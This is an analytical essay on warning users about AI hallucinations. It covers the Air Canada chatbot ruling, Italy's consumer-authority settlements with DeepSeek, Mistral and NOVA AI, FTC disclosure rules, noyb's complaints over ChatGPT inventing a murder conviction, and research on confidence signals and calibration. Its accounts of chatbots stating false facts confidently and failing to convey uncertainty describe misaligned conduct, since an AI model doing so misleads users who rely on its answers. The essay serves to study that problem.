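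Rivers's decision does not mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong. If there had been one, Air Canada could have argued that it was unreasonable for Moffatt to rely on the reply. A disclaimer has more force here than in a defamation case because the person who reads it also brings the claim. An instruction to confirm the refund rules on the linked page before buying would still have been more useful than a generic disclaimer, because it would have told Moffatt what to check and when.

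## Italy's DeepSeek case and consumer-law standards for warnings

Jake Moffatt could bring a claim against Air Canada only after he had lost money. A consumer protection authority can act earlier, and can examine the warning rather than a wrong answer. In 2025 Italy's competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, examined whether DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a free chatbot, had told Italians clearly enough that the chatbot can invent facts.

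AGCM relied on Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which implement an EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Under these rules, a company can mislead people without saying anything false. It commits an unfair practice if it omits or obscures information that an average consumer needs, and this could change the consumer's decision. The average consumer is normally informed and reasonably careful, so a true statement somewhere on the company's website is not enough if such a person would miss it or not understand it. The rules also cover free services, and AGCM treated the choice to use DeepSeek rather than a rival as the relevant decision.

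### The warning AGCM objected to

AGCM opened the case on 2 April 2025. It received no confirmation that its letter had reached DeepSeek, so it published the letter in AGCM's *Bollettino N. 23 del 16 giugno 2025* (2025). The only warning it had found in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which stayed in English even when a user wrote and received an answer in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages had no warning about invented facts.

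DeepSeek was much more candid in its terms of use, where it said that answers "may contain errors or omissions" and that the consequences of relying on them would be "borne by you alone". But users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link to read the terms, which were also in English. AGCM argued that terms users have to look for cannot make up for a missing warning in the chat window.

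AGCM called the line in the chat window, "For reference only", excessively generic. It indicates how the company wants people to treat an answer, but not that the answer may be false. AGCM thought people would therefore choose DeepSeek because they mistakenly believed they could fully rely on it, and might then rely on it for decisions about their health, money or legal affairs.

DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate invented facts, that it was already working to reduce them, and that its users were well enough informed. It also pointed to a second notice, "This response is AI generated, for reference only", which it placed inside answers on sensitive subjects.

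### The commitments that closed the case

AGCM can accept binding commitments from a company and close a case without deciding whether the company broke the law. It closed the DeepSeek case this way on 16 December 2025 (AGCM, 2025), and the decision became public on 5 January 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). AGCM's criticisms of the old warning therefore remain allegations. The table compares that warning with the new wording, translated from the decision and from DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025).

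| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Below the box where users type | "AI-generated, for reference only" | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" |
| Sign-up page | No warning | The same message, before the "Register" button |
| Answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance | "This response is AI generated, for reference only" | "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy", at the end of the answer |
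| Terms of use | In English, linked from the bottom of the home page | In Italian for users in Italy, linked from the sign-up page and the chat window |

The banner below the typing box stays on screen, and it appears in Italian whenever the user writes in Italian. DeepSeek had 90 days to make the changes and 120 days to report back. The commitments have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. AGCM can suspend DeepSeek's business for up to 30 days if it breaks them repeatedly.

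AGCM judged the new banner effective because of its text, language, colour, type size and link to the terms, and singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. The new sentence is a real improvement by the guidelines of Wogalter and colleagues, because it describes the hazard and includes an instruction, and the old one did neither. It still doesn't mention what could happen to someone who relies on a wrong answer, or how to check one.

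DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering low-quality material out of the training data, training the model on questions chosen to expose them, penalizing them during training, and favouring authoritative sources when the chatbot searches the web. AGCM welcomed these measures, which a safety engineer would put first, but wrote that the better warnings alone were enough to meet its objections. That is understandable, because it had accused DeepSeek of informing users badly, not of building a bad chatbot. The commitments do not require DeepSeek to reach any particular error rate.

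### Mistral, NOVA AI and search engines

AGCM closed two similar cases in 2026. One, decided on 17 February, concerned Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral (AGCM, 2026). Mistral argued, much as Google did in Munich, that everyone knows AI systems can invent facts. It also pointed to a help page on the subject, terms that popped up on first use, and advice in the answers themselves to verify them where necessary. AGCM's assessment does not address the argument about common knowledge, so that argument remains open in Italy.

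Mistral's new web notice reads, in translation, "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more." In the app, where there is less room, Mistral shortened this to "Possible errors in the answers. Find out more." AGCM praised both versions for clearly inviting users to verify the answers, but the app version contains no such invitation, so AGCM evidently did not examine the wording closely.

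The other case concerned NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots through one interface. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the service's operator agreed to add warnings and to make clear that it does not combine or process the chatbots' answers. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* described the three outcomes as a "concrete benchmark" for adequate transparency. They suggest that the minimum is a permanent notice in the user's own language that mentions errors. But they are weak authority for what the law requires, because they are negotiated settlements without a finding of infringement.

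None of the three cases concerned Google, but Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, argued that DeepSeek and Mistral work as AI search engines and so fall under its powers to enforce the EU's Digital Services Act. AGCM disagreed, noting that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user switches that function on and the question calls for it. AGCM also typed "Hi, how are you?" into both services. DeepSeek answered that it was well, while Google returned results about a song by Dalida.

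That argument would not work for AI Overviews, which are part of a search engine. But AGCM also argued that it can act against unfair commercial practices in regulated sectors unless the sector's own rules impose incompatible duties. On that view, it could also examine Google's disclaimer.

Google's wording would probably meet the standard, because its recent fine print mentions mistakes and tells people to double-check. Its placement is more open to challenge, at least where readers have to press "Show more" to see the warning, as the Guardian found with health answers. Those readers are much like the DeepSeek users who had to look for the terms of use. Google also cannot warn people at sign-up, as DeepSeek now does, because AI Overviews don't require one.

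### Fine print in American advertising

In the United States, the FTC requires disclosures in advertisements to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC staff's *.com Disclosures* (2013) tells advertisers to put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim that makes it necessary, and to make sure it works on every device people may use. In a post for businesses, the FTC wrote that consumers "don't have to hunt for" a disclosure that meets the standard.

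Lawyers still advise companies along these lines. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) asks advertisers whether their disclosures are "unavoidable" and whether they could put the information into the claim itself. According to the National Law Review, the FTC's position is that advertisers should not use a format that has no room for an effective disclosure. AGCM, by contrast, let Mistral shorten its warning to fit the app.

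A disclosure can narrow an otherwise true claim, but it cannot correct a false one, even when it is well placed. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Revises Online Advertising Disclosure Guidelines* (2013) lists among the basic rules that an advertiser "cannot cure a false claim with a disclosure". FindLaw quotes the FTC's related warning that advertisers may not use fine print to contradict other statements in an advertisement or to clear up a false impression.

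Suppose a search company advertises "answers you can trust" in large type, with the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" in small type underneath. If people take the slogan to mean that they don't need to check the answers, the disclaimer contradicts it, and the company has to change the slogan. If the company instead advertises "quick summaries, with links for checking", the same disclaimer is consistent with the claim and only has to be easy to see.

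Google's statements fall between these examples, since it says it has high confidence in the Overviews it shows but admits that they will make mistakes. Both can be true of a system that is usually right. The FTC's guidance applies more clearly to how Google promotes Overviews than to the Overviews themselves, which are not advertisements. The guidance therefore supports a stronger objection to hiding the disclaimer than to including one.

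### The duty of accuracy in EU data law

Consumer law requires companies to tell people enough about their products. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires the personal data that companies record or state to be accurate, and companies must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints arguing that OpenAI cannot meet this duty with a disclaimer.

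The first complaint, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. He asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company told him this was impossible. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could only block data in response to certain prompts.

The second complaint concerns a far worse error. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes how Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. ChatGPT displayed a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Kleanthi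 Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, said that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away".

OpenAI said it was still looking for ways to improve accuracy and that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to a press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began searching the web for information about people. This helps OpenAI's case that it is taking reasonable steps, but the disclaimer had no part in these product improvements.

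European privacy regulators have supported noyb's main point. In May 2024 their ChatGPT task force reported that OpenAI's transparency measures helped to prevent people from misinterpreting ChatGPT's output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in iTnews Asia, *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards*, 2024; also reported in Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). But the task force did not rule on a complaint, and neither of noyb's two complaints has led to a published decision.

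Both complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission passed the Schrems complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, the last step listed on noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024). Holmen's complaint was still pending about 20 months after he filed it, according to noyb (2025).

The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented statement is personal data at all. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If they are right, a company could argue that its disclaimer made the statement look less like fact, as OpenAI did in *Walters*. That would be difficult in Holmen's case, because the true details made the story more believable. A ruling for noyb would help people about whom an AI system states falsehoods, but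 not a reader given a wrong answer about liver tests, because that answer contains no personal data.

### Did the new warnings change what users do?

AGCM concluded that DeepSeek's commitments would let consumers make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the chatbot. Its decision cites no test with users. DeepSeek's promised reports are meant to prove that it has added the banner, made the information clearer and carried out its work on the model. They don't have to show that anyone notices the banner or checks more answers. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of how any of the three Italian remedies affected users.

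The FTC tested testimonial disclaimers on consumers before it stopped accepting them as a safeguard. AGCM could have asked DeepSeek for a similar test. During the 90 days it had to make the changes, DeepSeek could have shown the new banner to a random half of its Italian users and compared how often the two groups opened sources or questioned an answer.

Without such a test, the best guide we have is experiments on other warnings. The instruction to check is promising, since a similar one seemed to help people with logic questions. But better placement alone may do little, and people can easily stop noticing a banner that is always on screen.

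The notice on medical, legal and financial answers is the most useful part of the remedy, because it appears only where a mistake could cause serious harm. But DeepSeek adds it based on the subject, not the chance of error, so a correct answer about aspirin carries the same two-sentence notice as an answer that invents a court ruling.

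## What an answer-specific display of uncertainty requires

DeepSeek shows a notice on medical answers because of their subject, regardless of how likely they are to be wrong. A display that tracks the chance of error requires a way to estimate that chance, a test of the estimate, a place on the page where readers will see it, and a rule for when to show no answer.

### What a signal adds to an average

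Suppose a search engine writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. With a generic disclaimer, the reader faces the same 10% chance of error every time. Now suppose software flags 150 answers as doubtful, and 70 of those are wrong.

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, under a generic disclaimer | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Flagged | 150 | 70 | 47% |
| Not flagged | 850 | 30 | 3.5% |

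A reader who checks all 150 flagged answers finds 70 errors, while a reader who picks answers at random has to check about 700 to find as many. The signal makes checking nearly five times as productive, though it misses 30 errors and flags 80 correct answers.

Readers still have to judge the stakes, since even a 3.5% risk may be too high for a drug dose.

### Estimating the chance of error

Estimating a model's confidence takes the least computation when it uses probabilities the model already produces. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, estimated a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its own answer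 was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

Token probabilities measure uncertainty less well in ordinary prose because they depend on wording as well as meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them, so a model can look uncertain about the answer when only the phrasing is uncertain.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, even if its maker keeps token probabilities private. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it can change with the wording of the request. *DualStake* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that search for information. The agent gives a score after each retrieval and another after the answer, so developers can compare its confidence before and after it writes.

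Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, they then calculate

semantic entropy = − Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c* and the sum runs over all the groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes named the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar wrong one. A split of seven to three would give an entropy of 0.61. The result is not itself a chance of error, so a developer has to convert it into one using answers that people have already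 checked.

For longer texts, the researchers split the text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Doing this for AI Overviews would take a lot of computation. The median Overview contains twelve claims, so even one question per claim would require 36 extra answers.

A search engine can also compare each claim with the pages cited for it, as Xu and colleagues did in their audit. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) calls the resulting record, which traces a statement to its evidence, a "receipt". A receipt gives readers evidence they can check, which a confidence score does not.

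### Testing the estimate

Developers need to know whether a stated 80% means that about 80% of such answers are right, a property called calibration. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*(*b*) / *N*) × |conf(*b*) − acc(*b*)|,

where *n*(*b*) is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total, and conf(*b*) and acc(*b*) are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. Zero is perfect. The result depends partly on how many bins the researcher chooses.

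A useful signal needs both calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If Google printed "90% of our answers are right" under every answer, and that was true, the expected calibration error would be zero, but the sentence would still be a generic disclaimer.

Researchers measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the uniform 90% scores 0.5 and the flag in the example scores 0.81.

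That is slightly better than Farquhar and colleagues achieved. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy based on token probabilities. The models are now old and answered without retrieving pages, so the result shows that a signal of about this quality is possible but not that Google has one.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number:

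Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. In the example, stating 90% for everything scores 0.090. Stating 53% for flagged answers and 96.5% for the rest scores 0.066, although both displays are perfectly calibrated.

### How well current models estimate their own errors

Some recent models state useful confidence figures, but others don't. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did worst, at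 0.367.

Within each company's range, the larger models were better calibrated, but a search company has good reason to use small, fast models because it generates vast numbers of answers instantly.

Results also varied by type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. The better models were slightly underconfident on questions that only someone who had been to a place could answer, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

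Other tests show how much calibration depends on the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, when the models worked on proofs. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by only 0.008. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.626 for GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, on a task that involved judging social science research. Models trained for that task did much better, but their errors still varied, ranging from 0.096 to 0.358 in the field of management.

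Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran for the company Toryx, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. A search engine would therefore have to adjust a model's stated confidence before showing it, and redo the adjustment whenever it changed models.

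Sánchez's main experiment resembles search more closely, because the models had to find evidence among documents. When irrelevant documents surrounded the useful ones, Gemini's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. Sánchez reports that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. The experiment had only 41 questions, and some of its conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.

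The largest of these tests, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures whether models decline to answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", defined in its *All evaluations* as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model can lower this rate by declining to answer.

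At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26%. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the most accurate models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to guess. No model led in all six domains. In more recent results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on an overall index running from −100 to 100, with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. These models still make many errors on hard questions that a confidence signal could catch.

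### Beside the claim and on first view

A display of uncertainty has to mark particular claims, because one score for a whole answer is of limited use. If each of twelve claims has a 97% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, the chance that all twelve are right is only 69%. A reader who saw the label "69% confident" would have to search all twelve claims for a mistake, and if there were one, it would probably be the only one.

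Readers also need to understand the display. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans who use chatbots and found that they interpreted confidence percentages in incompatible ways. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A person who reads 85% this way will check less because of the display.

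In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people using AI to answer medical questions, several participants likewise complained that they could not tell how the system worked out its certainty. A short reason for the uncertainty would avoid much of this confusion. "None of the linked pages gives this dose" describes the problem and implies what to do about it, which "62% confident" does not. Warren's interviewees wanted excerpts from the sources so that they would not have to open a page and search for the relevant passage.

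The mark also has to be visible when the answer first appears, because even a precise note comes too late if readers have to click "Show more" to see it.

### What readers do with a signal

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can tell how uncertain a model is when its answer gives no indication. Across the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

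The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

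The researchers then varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". To simulate an honest system, they kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, though, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. A signal of uncertainty improves decisions only if the reader can act on it, and most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they did overrule the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

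*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tests hedges attached to individual answers. In the experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Three groups also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

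First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People with no AI answers were right 74.2% of the time, so first-person hedges restored most of the accuracy people lost by using a system that was wrong half the time.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the experiment tested their wording rather than their accuracy. The results still show why accuracy matters. In the first-person group, 52.0% of participants answered correctly when the AI hedged a wrong answer, compared with 43.6% when it did not. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered the share of correct answers from 92.2% to 89.2%.

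If those rates held for the 1,000 answers in the example, hedging the 150 flagged ones would gain about six right decisions and lose about two. Hedging 150 answers at random would gain about one and lose about four. This rough calculation is based on an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that random hedging helps when half the answers are wrong and does harm when nine in ten are right.

The best evidence for a signal linked to accuracy comes from search. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. In the first, with 90 participants, AI search roughly halved the time per choice and was as accurate as ordinary search on routine comparisons. On a comparison that the AI tended to get wrong, 47% of its users chose correctly,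 compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

In the second experiment, 120 people had the AI tool. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given those measurements a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlighting, plus green on the more probable measurements. On the difficult comparison, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colors.

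The red highlighting worked because people searched again, and they did so mainly when the answer was wrong. Among participants who had asked for the full comparison in one go, 15 of 31 with highlighting followed up meaningfully on the difficult task, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the previous, easier task, 5 of 24 with highlighting did.

These conditions favored highlighting. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first search in the difficult task, so the red marks pointed to real errors and a second search usually corrected them. A live search engine could not guarantee that its marks would point to real errors or that a second search would correct them. This may also explain why highlighting did less well in other studies. Li and Aral chose the colors by hand and measured only trust, while Bo and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain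 words led people to reject good advice along with bad.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 Americans, who each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a high or low confidence signal, unrelated to whether the answer was right. High confidence raised ratings of accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correct answers were rated higher than incorrect ones by almost exactly the same amount. The effect is small, but a carelessly assigned label could cancel out what little readers can tell about accuracy from the text itself.

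### When to withhold the answer

A search engine doesn't have to show a doubtful answer with a flag. It can leave the reader with the links. Let a right answer be worth *b* to the reader, compared with seeing only the links, and let accepting a wrong one cost *c*. If the chance of error is *p*, showing the answer is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc* on average. That is positive only when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

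The table applies this rule to the example.

| Cost of a wrong answer, compared with the value of a right one | Show if chance of error is below | Flagged answers (47%) | Unflagged answers (3.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Show | Show |
| 9 times | 10% | Withhold | Show |
| 99 times | 1% | Withhold | Withhold |

Without a signal, the search engine can only show all 1,000 answers or none. In the middle row, if a right answer counts as one point, showing them all gains 900 points and loses 900. Showing only the unflagged answers gains 820 and loses 270, so readers end up 550 points ahead.

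Another option is to show flagged answers with a warning, but its value depends heavily on whether readers check them. Suppose checking an answer always shows whether it is right and uses up half a point. If readers check all 150 flagged answers, they gain 80 points from the right ones and lose 75 to checking, a net gain of only 5. If they accept them all unchecked, they lose 550. The warning is better than withholding only if readers check more than 99% of the flagged answers. Hardly any warning described so far has come close to that, so by this calculation, withholding is better when errors are serious, and a flag is enough when they are minor.

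Google says it shows an Overview when it has high confidence in the Overview's quality, but it doesn't define "high" with a number. A threshold reasonable for sports results would be much too lenient for liver tests, so a company would have to set different thresholds for different subjects and be able to defend each one.

### Answers without a flag

Flags could make the errors they miss more convincing. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with news headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people found the unmarked false ones more believable than a control group did, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked those headlines.

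The same could happen with the 30 missed errors in the example. Some extra trust in unflagged answers would be justified, because they are less likely to be wrong than the average answer. But readers might treat the 3.5% error rate as zero and stop checking.

Even so, most readers would probably catch more errors than before. Someone who used to check 100 answers at random would have found about 10 errors. If that person now checks only the flagged answers, they would find 70. Only people who used to check more than 700 of the 1,000 answers would find fewer errors than before. But this depends on how many errors the flags catch. If they caught only 8 of the 100, the person who used to check 100 answers would also find fewer errors.

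In a second study, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared. A search engine could similarly distinguish between claims that a source supports, claims that look doubtful, and claims it has not checked. It would have to word the label for supported claims carefully, since "supported by the linked page" does not mean "true".

### Unusual questions and wrong sources

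Confidence estimates are least reliable on the questions where readers most need them. Farquhar and colleagues found that a detector trained on examples of right and wrong answers became less accurate when the new questions came from a different source. Semantic entropy performed better on those questions because it needs no such examples. A search company will have few checked answers to the questions people ask about obscure illnesses, small companies and that morning's events.

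But semantic entropy only detects answers that vary from one attempt to the next. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so the wrong answer gets an entropy of 0 and looks certain.

Retrieval makes this problem worse. If the top page gives a wrong dose, a model that summarizes it faithfully will probably give the same dose in all ten attempts, and a source check will confirm that the page supports it. To catch the error, the search engine would have to compare independent pages and assess how reliable each one is.

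These limits are a good reason to keep a general warning alongside the specific signals. The software can't flag errors it has no way to detect, and readers should know that such errors exist.

### Too many flags

Readers may also soon learn to skip flags if they see too many. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 58% of Overviews contained at least one claim without adequate support. If Google flagged every such claim, most answers would carry a flag, often on a trivial detail. Google would have to flag only claims that matter to the answer and are likely to be wrong.

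Avoiding false alarms becomes harder as the answers improve. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the software is as good as before at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It would flag 7 wrong answers and about 88 right ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. To lower that share, the company would need a more accurate signal or a stricter threshold, which would miss more of the errors.

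The experiments with accuracy-linked signals don't show how quickly people would tire of them, because Spatharioti's participants made only three choices and Warren's saw a single answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that in real use people encounter several kinds of cue at once, and that records of their conversations reveal little about what they privately believe or later decide.

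### Why a company might prefer to sound sure

Companies have a commercial reason not to display uncertainty. Kim's participants were less inclined to use the system after reading its first-person hedges, with average scores falling from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

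A confidence score could also increase a company's legal risk. In *Walters*, OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not prove that it knew a particular statement was probably false. A company that showed an accusation its own software had scored as probably false might find that defense harder to use. This risk gives companies a reason to withhold such statements, but also a reason not to calculate the score.

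Readers lose trust in a confident answer when they discover it is wrong. Warren and colleagues eventually told participants whether the answer was right. Trust fell by about 1.4 points on average when it was wrong, and it fell most when the wrong answer had sounded confident. But search users often don't discover mistakes, so the company may never lose their trust.

Showing uncertainty does not necessarily drive users away. In the car experiment, people with highlighting rated the tool's reliability and the experience slightly lower on average than people without it, but the differences were not significant and the groups were small.

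### What search products show

Answer-specific displays already exist in limited forms. In 2023 Google added a button to its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, that highlighted statements in green or orange after comparing them with search results. Li and Aral tested much the same kind of highlighting in their experiment and describe it as a common design in generative AI. Bard's readers had to press the button, so those who already trusted the answer were unlikely to see the colors.

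Some AI search engines also hedge in their prose. Kim and colleagues noted that such phrases were already in use at the time of their study, but earlier research had found them a poor guide to accuracy. Microsoft's guidance for designers gives examples of hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that…", and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them with real users.

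For AI Overviews, Google relies on links, a fixed disclaimer, and withholding some answers. As of early December 2026, no published account appears to describe marks on individual claims that vary with how likely each claim is to be wrong. Google's corroboration step already looks for pages that support what the model has written, so the company may have much of the information it would need to add such marks. Google shows readers the links this step produces but does not mark sentences for which it found no support.
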